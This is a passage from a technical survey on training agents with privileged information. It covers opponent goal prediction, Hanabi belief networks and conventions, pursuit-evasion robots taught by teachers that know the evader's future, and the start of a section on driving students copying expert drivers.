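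These agents infer fairly simple traits of a partner, namely how fast or reliable it is. The study doesn't test whether reward alone would teach an agent what its partner has seen or believes. A privileged target should be most useful where such knowledge would help the agent but rewards are too rare or noisy to teach it.

### Blanking out the prediction

An explicit model of another agent may help by supplying predictions during use or by improving training. *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (Petran and Edelkamp, 2027; released October 2026) separates these two effects by removing the predictions after training. Petran and Edelkamp trained agents to compete for food on 11×11 grids. The agents could see either two or five cells in each direction, and not through walls.

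The model predicts where the opponent is heading, using training labels that come from the full state. After each game, a program goes backwards through the record, finds each piece of food the opponent reached, and marks it as the opponent's goal for the steps leading up to it. A transformer learns to use the agent's own observations to produce a map of the probability that each cell is that goal. If two distant cells are equally likely, the map can give each a probability of one half, whereas predicting a position with squared error would give a misleading average of the two.

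Each step is labelled with the food the opponent eventually reached, which isn't always the food it was heading for at the time. The training opponent heads for the nearest food it knows of, but gives up if it believes the learner is closer. The steps it took towards the abandoned food are then labelled with the next food it reached. So the model learns both what the opponent's plans are and how they turn out against a particular learner.

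Petran and Edelkamp compared this agent with one that had the same network but no goal map. They also tested the trained agent with its map replaced by zeros. The opponents were the one used in training, a forager that picks food at random, and a tracker that sees the full state, races to the food nearest the learner and waits there. The learner had not met the forager or the tracker in training, although the goal model had seen the forager in its preliminary training.

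The table gives the agent's advantage over the one without the goal map, in pieces of food per game, before and after blanking. These games have seven pieces of food spread out behind walls, so an even share is 3.5. With three-step returns, which bootstrap only after three steps of actual reward, both agents trained well. With one-step returns, training without the goal map was unstable.

| Opponent | Cells visible in each direction | Three-step returns | One-step returns |
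|---|---|---|---|
| Training opponent | 2 | +0.64 → −0.47 | +0.71 → +0.28 |
| Training opponent | 5 | +0.41 → −0.07 | +1.50 → +0.84 |
| Random forager | 2 | +0.31 → −0.37 | +0.66 → +0.42 |
| Random forager | 5 | +0.52 → +0.28 | +1.16 → +0.92 |
| Tracker | 2 | +0.12 → −0.26 | +0.52 → +0.52 |
| Tracker | 5 | +0.02 → −0.10 | +1.13 → +0.87 |

Where training went well, blanking the predictions removed the whole advantage in five of the six cases and about half of it in the sixth, so the benefit came from using the predictions while acting. Where training was unstable, between 39% and 100% of the advantage remained, because the model had mainly helped the agent learn a sound policy that it could follow without the predictions. On a second map, with five pieces of food close together, over 90% of the advantage remained in the cases where the agent without the goal map trained badly. In the other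 cases there was little advantage to lose, because an agent beaten to one piece of food could easily reach another.

The advantage nearly disappears against the tracker when training goes well. Petran and Edelkamp's explanation is that the tracker's goal depends on the learner's own position, which the learner already knows. A forager's goal, by contrast, is a fact about the world that the learner can't see but can infer from the forager's movements.

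The scores with the goal map zeroed out probably understate how well the agent could play without predictions. A real goal map always adds up to 1, so the network never received an all-zero map in training, and some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar input. Swapping in a goal map from another game would remove the information while keeping the input realistic. Each setting had only three training runs, and the table leaves out one run without the goal map that collapsed completely.

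The agent without the goal map was at a further disadvantage, because the map summarises a history of observations that this agent didn't receive. Petran and Edelkamp acknowledge that the steadier training may come from the history rather than from predicting goals. They also gave both agents a running estimate of where the food and the opponent were. The goal map's advantage against the training opponent, averaged over both kinds of return, then fell from 0.96 to 0.04 when the agents could see five cells, and from 0.90 to 0.60 when they could see only two.

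## Beliefs about hidden cards in Hanabi

LIAM's partner model predicts what a partner sees. In Hanabi, the card game with the large gap between self-play and cross-play, a player instead has to infer its own cards, mainly from the actions of a partner who can see them.

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards facing outwards, so only the partner can see them. The team builds a stack from 1 to 5 in each colour and scores a point for every card it adds, up to 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a rank and points out every matching card in the partner's hand. The team starts with eight hint tokens. Each hint uses one, and each discard restores one. If a player plays a card that fits on no stack,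 the team loses one of its three lives, and a team that loses all three scores zero. Because hints are scarce, good players infer more from them than their literal content.

### Predicting a hand card by card

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Learned Belief Search*, trained a network to predict a player's own hand. They first trained a policy by self-play and froze it, then let it play a large number of games against itself. The simulator knows every hand, so it can supply the true cards as labels. One recurrent network reads the player's history, h, and another predicts the five cards from oldest to newest:

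b(c₁, …, c₅ | h) = p(c₁ | h) · p(c₂ | c₁, h) · … · p(c₅ | c₁, …, c₄, h)

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the true hand. After training, the network needs only the history.

Each prediction depends on the ones before it because the cards in a hand aren't independent. Suppose a player knows that two of its cards are 5s, and that only the red and blue 5s are still unseen. Each card is equally likely to be red or blue. A network that predicted them separately would give half its probability to hands with two red 5s or two blue 5s, which are impossible because there is only one 5 of each color. Predicting the second card given the first lets the network rule those hands out.

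An agent can also compute the belief exactly by listing every possible hand and checking whether the partner's policy would have acted as it did. But SPARTA, a search program that does this, took 215 seconds per game and ran out of memory in a variant with seven cards per hand. Hu and colleagues found that, in games between copies of the frozen policy, the learned belief was much more accurate than one based only on the rules, but less accurate than the exact belief, especially late in the game.

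### Searching with sampled hands

Learned Belief Search uses the network to improve the frozen policy's moves during a game. On its turn, the searching player samples hands from the network and drops any that contradict what it can see. It then simulates each legal action with the remaining hands. In each simulation, the frozen policy plays for both players, typically for 16 turns, then estimates the value of the rest of the game. The player departs from the policy's usual action only if another action scores more than 0.05 points higher on average.

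This resembles the sampling method GIB used in bridge but avoids both of that method's errors. Each player in the imagined games acts on its own history, so no player benefits from seeing hidden cards. The belief network has also learned what the partner's past actions reveal.

The search raised a strong policy's average score from 24.08 to 24.48, close to the 24.52 that exact search achieved, and took 47 seconds per game. It raised the score of a weak policy, trained for one hour, from 15.38 to 19.27. In the seven-card variant, where exact search failed, it raised the score from 23.67 to 24.26.

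These gains come from games in which only one player searched. When both players searched, the strong policy scored 24.34, lower than when only one did. The belief network had learned from games played by the frozen policy, and a searching partner sometimes chooses moves that policy would not. The beliefs therefore became less accurate, even though the partner had the same training and searched only to play better.

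In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2026) combined the same network designs with a different search in a program called Ataraxos. Its Hanabi score rose from 24.454 without search to 24.614 with one player searching and 24.654 with both. Ataraxos limits how far a search can move a player from its usual policy, which may be why adding a second searcher didn't lower the score.

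Search needed this limit in Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identities of their pieces. The agent Ataraxos had an Elo rating of 2218 with search and 2095 without it. When Sokota and colleagues kept the search but removed the term that holds it close to the usual policy, the rating fell to 1733. They explain that the search then exploits quirks of its own policy that other opponents don't share. Replacing the learned belief with one that assumes random past moves lowered the rating only to 2148, and the confidence intervals for 2148 and 2218 overlap.

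### When a hint means something else

Suppose a partner's first hint identifies one of a player's cards as green. Nobody has played a card yet, and the player can see no other green ones. Based on the rules alone, the probability that the card is a 1, the only playable green card, is 3/10. If the pair only gives colour hints for playable cards, the hint also means that the card is playable, so it must be a 1.

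A network trained on this pair's games might give 96% to the green 1 and 1% to each of the other four green cards. With a partner who follows the convention, its average loss is 0.04, compared with 1.20 for a belief based only on the rules. With a partner who points out green cards of any rank, its average loss is 3.24, compared with 1.56 for the rules-only belief. So with a different partner, a belief trained on one convention can have a higher loss than one based only on the rules. Its loss can even be higher than the 3.22 that comes from ignoring the hint and giving all 25 kinds of card equal probability.

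*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example from a small version of the game played by two language models. Gemini 3 Pro gave the hint "1" to get its partner, GPT-5.2, to play a red 1. The hint also applied to an older card, a yellow 1 that was useless because the team had already played a yellow 1. GPT-5.2 inferred that both cards were playable, as human players often do because they try to hint only at useful cards. With one life left, it chose to play the older card.

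### Beliefs trained on one, six and twelve policies

Muglich and colleagues tested whether a belief network could learn to interpret the play of partners it had not encountered in training. They started with the thirteen policies mentioned earlier, which were trained with SAD (simplified action decoder) and scored 23.97 in self-play but 6.258 in cross-play. They also trained twelve policies with Other-Play, a method that discourages conventions based on arbitrary choices between equivalent options, such as which colour to use for a signal. These averaged 23.1 in self-play and 16.88 in cross-play.

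For each group, they trained belief networks on games played by one, six or twelve policies and tested each network on a policy it hadn't seen. Networks trained on several policies predicted the hidden cards almost as accurately as a network trained on the test policy itself. These networks had therefore learned to use information in a new partner's actions that a rules-only belief leaves out.

The SAD policies' signals mostly showed what to do with a card, such as whether to play or discard it, while the Other-Play policies' signals identified the card. A network can therefore infer what a partner is signaling it to do with a card without inferring exactly which card it is.

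Muglich and colleagues then used the beliefs in play. They trained agents to play well with six policies from a group and tested them with the group's remaining policies. Some agents also received the internal state of the six-policy belief network as an input. The table gives average scores with unfamiliar partners.

| Partners | Agent receives the belief network's state | No search | Search with a one-policy belief | Search with a six-policy belief |
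|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | No | 10.29 | 11.32 | 12.01 |
| SAD | Yes | 12.36 | 12.03 | 12.47 |
| Other-Play | No | 17.49 | 17.81 | 18.31 |
| Other-Play | Yes | 18.30 | 17.99 | 18.41 |

When the agent already had the six-policy network's state, searching with a one-policy belief lowered its score by about 0.3 points in both groups. The standard errors are between 0.8 and 1.1 points, so these drops are weak evidence of harm. One-policy beliefs sometimes helped. With Other-Play partners, an agent that received a SAD-trained network's state improved from 18.11 to 18.68 when it searched with one-policy SAD beliefs, and to 18.99 with a six-policy belief.

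Giving the agent the six-policy network's state produced the clearest gain, raising its score with SAD partners from 10.29 to 12.36. But even the best score with these partners, 12.47, is only about half of what they score in self-play.

### What the true cards contribute

The labels in all these experiments are correct, so the error must come from the partners who generated the games. If c is a possible hand, a perfectly trained network learns

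b(c | h) = N(c) · Πₜ π₂(aₜ | hₜ(c)) / C

N(c) is the number of deals that fit both c and everything the player has seen. The product covers the partner's past actions, π₂ is the training partner's policy, and hₜ(c) is the history the partner would have had at turn t if the player's hand were c. C makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula applies the earlier Bayes update over the whole game. With a new partner, N(c) is still right, but π₂ no longer describes how the partner acts. More games with the old partner therefore bring the network closer to a belief that is wrong for the new one.

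Training on the true cards helps the network fit π₂. Without them, a player learns what a card was only after playing or discarding it. The simulator labels every card on every turn, including those that stay hidden until the game ends. The network can therefore learn a convention in more detail and become more certain of it, which improves its accuracy with the old partner but could make it more wrong with a new one. One could measure this effect by training the same network using only the cards that players reveal during the game, then comparing how confident the two versions are with unfamiliar partners.

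The failure can occur without the labels, though, since the SAD policies already played badly together before Muglich and colleagues trained any belief networks on their games. The same kind of labels also made the six- and twelve-policy networks accurate with new partners, because the games they came from showed a range of conventions.

### Interpreting past actions as random

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) keeps the true-card labels but changes the partner. An agent interprets all past actions as if a fixed policy, π₀, had taken them, so π₀ replaces π₂ in the formula for b(c | h). If π₀ chooses at random, it takes each action with the same probability whatever the hand, so the product cancels and leaves only N(c). In Hanabi this is very nearly true, but not exactly, because the number of legal hints depends on the hand. The agent then takes the hint "green" to mean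 only that the hinted cards are green.

It is essential that the agent still expects sensible actions in the future. Hu and colleagues show why with a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob must guess which. A correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a light, which means nothing by itself, or give up 5 to remove a barrier and let Bob see the pet. She can also quit for a reward of 1.

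Self-play agents signal the pet with the light, but "on" means "cat" in some runs and "dog" in others, so pairs from different runs score either 10 or −10. Off-Belief agents remove the barrier and score 5, including with partners from other runs. An agent that expected Bob to act at random in future as well would quit, because a random Bob would ignore what he saw.

To apply this to Hanabi, Hu and colleagues trained a belief network on the true hands in games between random players. The learning agent plays real games but learns the value of its actions from imagined ones. The training procedure samples a hand from the belief network, then simulates the agent's action and the partner's reply. Giving ordinary self-play agents the rules-only belief wouldn't work, because they could still develop conventions.

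Hu and colleagues prove that, for a given π₀ and a fixed amount of randomness in the learned policy, there is only one solution, so independent runs should learn the same policy. The proof assumes that players take turns. If they act at the same time, as at the two stations, the method can settle on either arrangement.

They also repeated the process, so that a level 2 agent interprets past actions as if a level 1 agent had taken them, a level 3 agent assumes a level 2 agent took them, and so on. The last column of the table gives scores for play with a bot that learned to imitate human players.

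| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With the human-imitating bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

SAD's cross-play score is lower in Hu and colleagues' test than the 6.258 that Muglich and colleagues report, but the first test used twelve policies and the second used thirteen. Both scores are far below level 1's 20.85. Level 1 and SAD both rely on privileged information during training. Level 1's belief network learned from the true hands, but these labels did no such damage because the network was trained on games between random players, who have no conventions to pick up.

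### What a player loses by ignoring intentions

Level 1 scores 3.2 points less than level 4 in self-play. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) shows where such losses arise. For every card played, it computes the exact probability that the card would fail, given only the visible cards and the literal content of the hints, and compares this with how often the cards actually failed.

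Based on the rules, 7.8% of the cards level 1 played were expected to fail, and 6.3% did. Level 4 played cards that looked much riskier, with a predicted failure rate of 22.3%, but only 2.5% failed. Level 1 passes up cards that its partner has good reason to want played, and its plays still fail more often. Pairs of human players on a Hanabi website relied on such cues even more, with a predicted failure rate of 31.4% and an actual rate of 5.3%.

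Ignoring intentions can also make a player overconfident. When level 1 agents played with a level 5 partner, the few cards they played without a hint pointing to them failed 19.5 percentage points more often than expected from the rules. A likely reason is that a level 5 agent tends to point out playable cards, so the lack of a hint suggests that a card isn't playable, but level 1 agents ignore this evidence.

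People made a similar error with AI partners. In human pairs, plays of cards that no hint had pointed to failed 22.3% of the time, compared with the 68.5% expected from the rules. In games with three AI agents from an earlier study, people's plays of such cards failed 84.3% of the time, compared with an expected 72.2%. People may have seen signals that their AI partners didn't intend, or missed the meaning of not getting a hint. Fukushima and colleagues can't distinguish between these explanations, and the two sets of games involved different people.

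People took similar risks with all three agents, judging by the rules. But 34.4% of their plays failed with the agent that didn't consider how people would interpret its hints, compared with 14.4% and 17.6% with the two that did.

### Partners who follow human conventions

Off-Belief Learning makes agents from independent training runs compatible with each other, but a new partner may follow conventions that none of them learned. Even at its higher levels, agents play better with some partners than with others. Between levels 2 and 4, scores rose from 18.74 to 21.78 with a bot that signals mainly by colour, but fell from 15.99 to 14.46 with one that signals mainly by rank.

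*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) provides bots that stand in for human players as more realistic partners, along with thousands of recorded human games. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues used two of these bots, trained on over 147,000 human games, and Will-Hanabi, a bot that follows a written set of conventions popular among experienced players.

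The study's own agents were Hanabi policies that language models wrote as computer code, tested in self-play and revised for up to two hours. Each model wrote some policies with access to the written conventions and others with only the rules. The table includes policies by Claude Fable 5.1.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Human-trained bots | Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play with extra randomness | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
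| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Code by Fable, rules only | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Code by Fable, with conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Network guided by GPT-6 Astra's code | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

Agents trained by self-play with extra randomness score almost the same in cross-play as in self-play, yet they lose more than half their points with the human-trained bots. A high cross-play score shows that separate runs of one method agree with each other, but not that they can interpret the actions of other kinds of partners. Off-Belief Learning does much better with the human-trained bots but scores only 5.19 with Will-Hanabi.

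The written conventions raised Fable's score with Will-Hanabi from 14.87 to 20.25, close to the 21.05 Will-Hanabi scores with itself. They slightly lowered Fable's score with the human-trained bots, so even explicit instructions help mainly when the partner follows them too. The four main language models also had some prior knowledge of human play, earning between 83% and 89% of the available points when asked to recall the written conventions. This may help explain Fable's 14.87 without instructions.

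Code policies scored lower in self-play, perhaps because it's hard to write rules for updating a belief over a long game. Chirra and colleagues therefore trained a recurrent network by self-play with an extra loss that pulled its actions towards those of the code. The extra loss steered the network towards human conventions, which it learned to use well through self-play. The network did well with every partner in the table, and scored higher with Will-Hanabi than that bot does with a copy of itself.

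These partners are all programs, and Chirra and colleagues caution against taking the scores as evidence of how well the agents would work with people in real settings. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) includes an evaluation with people, in other games where players see only part of the scene. Its agents combine a representation of the partner's behavior with a network that infers the partner's hidden state, and they achieved the best average results in versions of Overcooked and two other environments.

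## A pursuit robot taught by a teacher that knows the evader's future

In the Hanabi experiments, the privileged labels describe cards that a player already holds. In *Learning Vision-based Pursuit-Evasion Robot Policies*, Bajcsy, Loquercio and colleagues (2023) trained a robot with labels that describe where another agent will go next. The four-legged robot has a camera that records colour and depth, and it has to catch an evader, either a person or another robot. In simulation, it runs at up to 3 metres per second and the evader at up to 2.5. It can usually catch the evader by following, but it gets there sooner if it heads for where the evader will be.

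### Four seconds in eight numbers

The teacher receives the evader's true position and heading relative to the pursuer, both now and for the next four seconds. An encoder compresses the future positions and headings into eight numbers, z. From z and the current relative position, the teacher chooses a forward speed and a turning rate five times a second. Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the policy together, so z keeps whatever helps the teacher catch the evader.

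If the evader follows a fixed plan, its movements over the next four seconds depend only on the evader. If it reacts to the pursuer, they also depend on what the pursuer does, so z partly describes how evaders respond to this particular teacher.

The student has to estimate z, the eight-number code, from what the robot can observe. An off-the-shelf detector finds the evader in the camera image and gives its relative position. A Kalman filter, a standard tracking method, combines the detections into a running estimate and a variance that measures its uncertainty. A recurrent network takes the history of estimates, variances and the robot's own commands, and outputs an estimate of z. Training penalises the student for differing from the teacher in either the code or the action. Since the student can't observe choices the evader hasn't made yet, the best it can learn is an average over the futures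 that fit its history.

### How the student learns to look around

Recordings of the teacher wouldn't show the student how to find an evader it has lost. The teacher always knows where the evader is and turns towards it at once, so its recordings contain few long stretches with the evader out of view. A student that copied them would eventually lose the evader and have no examples to follow.

Bajcsy and colleagues therefore used DAgger, in which the student acts and the teacher only labels each situation. The data then includes situations where the student lost the evader through its own mistakes. Each label contains the teacher's code and its action. After each round, the student trains on all the data collected so far.

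The filter's variance rises with every step the evader is out of view and falls with every detection, so the student can distinguish a fresh sighting from an old one. The variance is far too low as a measure of uncertainty, because the filter assumes that the evader stands still. With the published settings, steady detections bring the standard deviation of each coordinate down to 0.2 metres. After a second without a detection it has risen to only 0.3 metres, although the evader may have run 2.5 metres. The recurrent network can still learn what a given value means in practice.

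The student learns to search even though its teacher never does. This is probably because the teacher's label for an unseen evader is to turn towards it, and the student learns the average of these turns. Suppose the robot has turned slightly to the left and still sees nothing. The area that has just left the picture on its right was empty, so more of the places where the evader could be are now on its left. The average label is therefore to keep turning left, and the robot scans until it finds the evader. This works because turning towards the evader and searching for it are the same movement. In Meher and colleagues' building, by contrast, walking straight to a chair in a known place takes very different movements from searching the rooms for one.

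### What the future adds

To measure the benefit, Bajcsy and colleagues used a very predictable evader. It always ran at full speed, alternating straight runs of two to four seconds with turns of about one second, and it kept the same timing throughout an episode. One pursuer saw only the evader's present position and trailed behind. A second also had a history of positions, which helped, but it still struggled to predict the evader's moves. The third had the same history and the same kind of recurrent network as the second, but it also learned to match the teacher's code, and it cut across the evader's path.

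Supervision from the evader's future trajectory cut the capture time to about a quarter, and training converged ten times faster than with history alone. All the pursuers in this test saw the evader's true relative position at every step, so the result is good evidence that future trajectories help a robot learn to infer another agent's intentions, but it doesn't show how well a robot can do this from camera detections.

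Bajcsy and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning without a teacher on the camera-based task, but the resulting policies never did better than chance. They attribute this to having to learn prediction, control and position estimation all at once. But a teacher isn't always necessary. In *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion*, Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated drone to chase another from camera images, using privileged information only in the critic. Their critic receives the true state and the policy's memory, and they prove that it gives unbiased updates without a second recurrent network. Over 20 training runs per method, policies trained with this critic did about as well as those trained with a state-only critic in an open arena, and slightly better in one with a wall that could hide the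 evader.

Future observations can also help in tasks that don't involve pursuit. *BeyondEgo* (2026) uses them as a training target for a humanoid robot that moves and handles objects. After training, the robot runs without the network that predicts these observations, but having trained with it raises the robot's success rate.

### Three evaders, three teachers

The evader in training determines which futures the teacher sees. Bajcsy and colleagues compared three kinds:

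- The random evader picks a new speed and turning rate every one to three seconds and ignores the pursuer. Three of the five speeds on its published list come to zero, so it spends about 60% of its time on the spot.
- The learned evader used reinforcement learning to escape from a teacher that had trained against the random one.
- The game-theoretic evader plays one side of a mathematically optimal chase, and its teacher plays the other.

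The optimal chase is a zero-sum game in which both sides always know the true relative position, x. Let V(x, t) be the outcome if both play perfectly from time t, with lower values better for the pursuer. The pursuer's command is then

u* = argminᵤ max_d ∇V(x, t) · f(x, u, d)

where u and d are the commands of the pursuer and the evader, f is the resulting change in x, and ∇V is the direction in which V rises fastest. Because f is linear in the commands, the best command is generally at a limit, such as a full turn to the left or to the right. A small error in x can switch it from one to the other. The teacher makes no such errors. A student that can't tell which side the evader is on averages the two turns and goes straight ahead.

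In tests from 500 random starting positions, pursuers with perfect position information caught the random and learned evaders equally fast, but the game-theoretic evader was harder to catch. When students had to rely on noisy estimates, performance dropped most for the one with the game-theoretic teacher. Bajcsy and colleagues conclude that a teacher's assumptions must be ones its student can meet, and that the game-theoretic teacher fails this test because it assumes an equilibrium between two players who see everything.

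The comparison has a confound, though. The game-theoretic teacher has no encoder, so its student learned from actions alone, without the code supervision that had made such a difference with the predictable evader. Training a student on only the actions of the random evader's teacher would show how much of the gap this explains.

*R2PS* (2025) takes the optimal capture times from a perfect-information solution and averages them over the pursuer's belief about where the evader is, instead of copying the optimal moves. Those times still assume that both sides can see everything from then on, as open-hand solutions in bridge do. *EgoPush* (2026) restricts what the teacher may observe before a camera-based student copies it, but its robot only pushes objects.

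### Evaders the pursuer hasn't met

Bajcsy and colleagues also tested each pursuer against the evaders it hadn't trained with. Pursuers trained against more skilful but less varied evaders overfitted to them. The random evader doesn't try to escape, yet the pursuer trained on the game-theoretic chase took about as long to catch it as to catch the optimal evader, apparently because it still modelled its opponent as an expert.

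In *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz (2026) give numbers for a similar failure. They trained two simulated drones against each other, one carrying a net. Both policies received the other drone's true position and velocity, so poor perception can't explain the result. The table gives the percentage of chases in a 40-metre arena that ended in a catch within ten seconds.

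| Pursuer | Hovering evader | Evader that follows a simple avoidance rule | Learned evader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flies straight at the evader | 100 | 15.9 | 24.6 |
| Standard interception rule | 97.5 | 68.8 | 49.2 |
| Learned pursuer | 20.7 | 34.0 | 66.5 |

The learned pursuer was the best at catching the evader it had trained with, but it caught a motionless drone in only a fifth of attempts. Usually it ran out of time. Gavin and colleagues suggest that it had probably never encountered a stationary evader and acted as if this one would flee at any moment. The policy had no memory, so it couldn't detect that the drone had been hovering for several seconds. In an 8-metre arena, where evaders have less room and probably came close to a standstill more often in training, it caught the hovering drone 90.7% of the time.

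The obvious remedy is to train against many opponents. In *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2025), pursuers trained against a pool of past evaders could still catch the older ones, while those trained against a single opponent did worse against most groups. But in *AgilePE* (2026), Tang, Chen and colleagues found that drones that always faced the latest opponent did best on average after the same amount of training, though each method had only two training runs.

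A pursuer can also adapt after training. Bajcsy and colleagues let each student chase the predictable evader, which none of them had met, and adjusted the student's encoder using what the evader did next. The student trained against the random evader tripled its capture rate within five minutes. The one trained against the learned evader started better but needed more data to improve. The one trained on the game-theoretic chase, which again had only actions to learn from, failed to adapt. The labels came from the simulator, but a future trajectory is privileged for only four seconds, after which a robot that had kept the evader in view could have recorded much of it itself.

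Identifying an opponent more accurately doesn't guarantee better decisions. Suppose an evader is 60% likely to be naive and 40% likely to be cunning. A tactic designed for naive evaders catches 90% of them but only 20% of cunning ones, while a cautious tactic catches 70% of both. The pursuer's best guess is that the evader is naive, but the tactic designed for naive evaders succeeds only 62% of the time overall, compared with 70% for the cautious tactic.

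Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues (2026), in *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games*, found this problem in simulated chases. Their evaders differed in how many steps ahead they reasoned about the pursuers, and the privileged label was the evader's true level. DAgger-style training made a classifier better at identifying the level and raised the pursuers' reward. A network trained on reward to choose tactics did better still, and it often chose a tactic meant for a different level. Bajcsy and colleagues' student learns only to match its teacher, so its training gives it no reason to hedge this way, though they mention that reinforcement learning could be added as a further stage.

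### Trials with people

When a real robot chased a person, the pursuers trained against the random and learned evaders behaved similarly. They turned to look for the person when they couldn't see them, and headed for where the person was going when they could. The pursuer trained against the learned evader anticipated slightly better and reacted faster. The pursuer trained in the game-theoretic chase searched inefficiently and made long detours. The pursuer trained against the random evader also chased a second robot that a human controlled remotely. Its strategic behaviour was easier to see in this chase than in those with people, probably because the second robot moved more like the simulated evaders.

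The project page for *Learning Vision-based Pursuit-Evasion Robot Policies* describes individual chases in words and videos. In one, a person swerves to trick the robot, which anticipates the swerve and keeps the person in view. In another, the robot predicts the person's path but fails to intercept them. Bajcsy and colleagues give no capture rates for these trials, so the trials show that the method can work outdoors but not how often. The people were also fairly easy opponents, since they dodged from moment to moment without a longer plan.

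### A laser-tag robot with a similar teacher

*Learning Visuomotor Policy for Multi-Robot Laser Tag Game* (Li and Zhao, 2026) provides the measurements missing from those trials. One to three wheeled robots chase an enemy robot around obstacles in a 4-metre square and try to keep a laser on it. The teacher knows the relative positions of the robots and obstacles, but not the enemy's future. The student receives a short series of camera images, with estimated depth and the detected robots marked. A hit means keeping the laser on the enemy for 15 frames in a row, about half a second. An episode lasts about 70 seconds.

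| Policy | Hits per episode | Episodes with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 48.6 | 10% |
| Student with memory, DAgger | 38.4 | 36% |
| Student without memory, DAgger | 29.6 | 40% |
| Student with memory, copying recordings | 5.3 | 48% |
| Student without memory, copying recordings | 0.0 | 80% |

DAgger made far more difference than memory. The best student scored about four fifths as many hits as the teacher but collided much more often, so it lost more from not seeing the obstacles than from not knowing the enemy's exact position. It also beat the best conventional system using the same camera. That system estimated the enemy's position and then planned a path, and it scored 33.0 hits with collisions in 42% of episodes. In 50 runs with real robots in unfamiliar surroundings, the student scored 31.0 hits, compared with 38.9 in simulation, and collided equally often in both.

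The enemy always started within the camera's view, so the game is a weaker test of searching than the outdoor chases. Even on real robots, a motion-tracking system gave the enemy everyone's position.

### Evaders that never lose sight of the pursuer

In Bajcsy and colleagues' simulations, the learned and game-theoretic evaders had the same advantage, because they always acted on the pursuer's true relative position, even when the pursuer was directly behind them. The Bayes update for interpreting another agent's actions uses the policy π₂(a₂ | h₂), which depends on what the evader has perceived, but the evaders in training followed π₂(a₂ | x), which depends on the true state. The pursuer could therefore learn how an evader responds to being chased, but not how it behaves when it hasn't noticed the pursuer or has lost sight of it.

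Suppose a robot comes up behind a jogger who hasn't heard it. The learned evader would already be swerving in that position, so a pursuer that trained with it should expect a swerve, but the jogger runs straight on. The pursuer also had no reason to learn to stay out of an evader's sight, because that never made a difference in training. Training with the random evader doesn't fix this, because that evader always ignores the pursuer and its movements carry no information about what it has seen.

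The evaders had no reason to hide either. The learned evader practised against a teacher that knew its true position and where it would go over the next four seconds, so staying out of view would not have helped. In one outdoor trial, a person escaped by staying outside the robot's field of view, which the simulated evader had never had reason to try. A simple experiment would be to hide the pursuer from the simulated evader some of the time and check whether the pursuer learns to approach from behind.

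Tang and colleagues trained both the pursuer and the evader with limited views. When a drone could not see its opponent, its policy received a fixed placeholder, and the evader earned more reward while it was outside the pursuer's view. One evader learned to dash behind a scripted pursuer, slow down as the pursuer turned, and then circle outside its field of view. In ten flights with real drones, the learned pursuer had the evader in view and within three metres 64% of the time, almost the same as in simulation. Motion capture supplied the positions, so these flights tested the tactics but not a camera.

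A robot that plans instead of learning can make the same mistake about what its opponent knows. *Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games* (Krusniak, Xu and colleagues, 2025) simulates a game of tag between two drones that each see only what is in front of them. If the pursuer spots the evader and updates its picture of the whole game to match, the evader in the pursuer's plans starts to act as if it had the same information. Krusniak and colleagues avoid this by tracking a joint distribution over the true positions and what each side might have seen. They adjust only about 10% of their samples to fit the planner's own observations, which keeps the plan close to reality but makes the model of the opponent somewhat less accurate.

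The drones also plan for what they might see later, so an evader unsure where the pursuer is may turn briefly to check. Planning this way lowered the pursuer's average cost, which is based on its distance from the evader, from 12.58 to 9.97 against an evader that didn't plan this way, and from 13.97 to 12.98 against one that did. The size of the gain is uncertain because each pairing had 20 trials and the standard errors were more than 1.

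In Maity (2023), *Efficient Communication for Pursuit-Evasion Games with Asymmetric Information*, the evader always knows where the pursuer is, while the pursuer depends on a radar station that can report the evader's position only a limited number of times. Because the pursuer knows the station's strategy, it can also learn something when no report arrives.

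## Driving students taught by experts that see through obstacles

The pursuit robot's teacher had data on where a single evader would go, but an expert driver in a simulator has exact data on every car and pedestrian nearby, including a pedestrian still hidden behind a parked van. A student that learns to copy this expert from camera images sees only the van. Much of the research on this problem uses CARLA, an open-source simulator of city traffic.

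### Learning from a driver with a map

Driving researchers still call this approach "learning by cheating", after the title of a 2019 paper by Chen, Zhou and colleagues. The team recorded four hours of driving by a hand-written autopilot that had access to the simulator's internal state. One network learned to copy the autopilot from an overhead map that marked the lanes, traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians. A second network, the student, learned to copy the first from a single forward-facing camera. Both networks also received the car's speed and a command such as "turn left", and both output a short series of points for the car to drive through.

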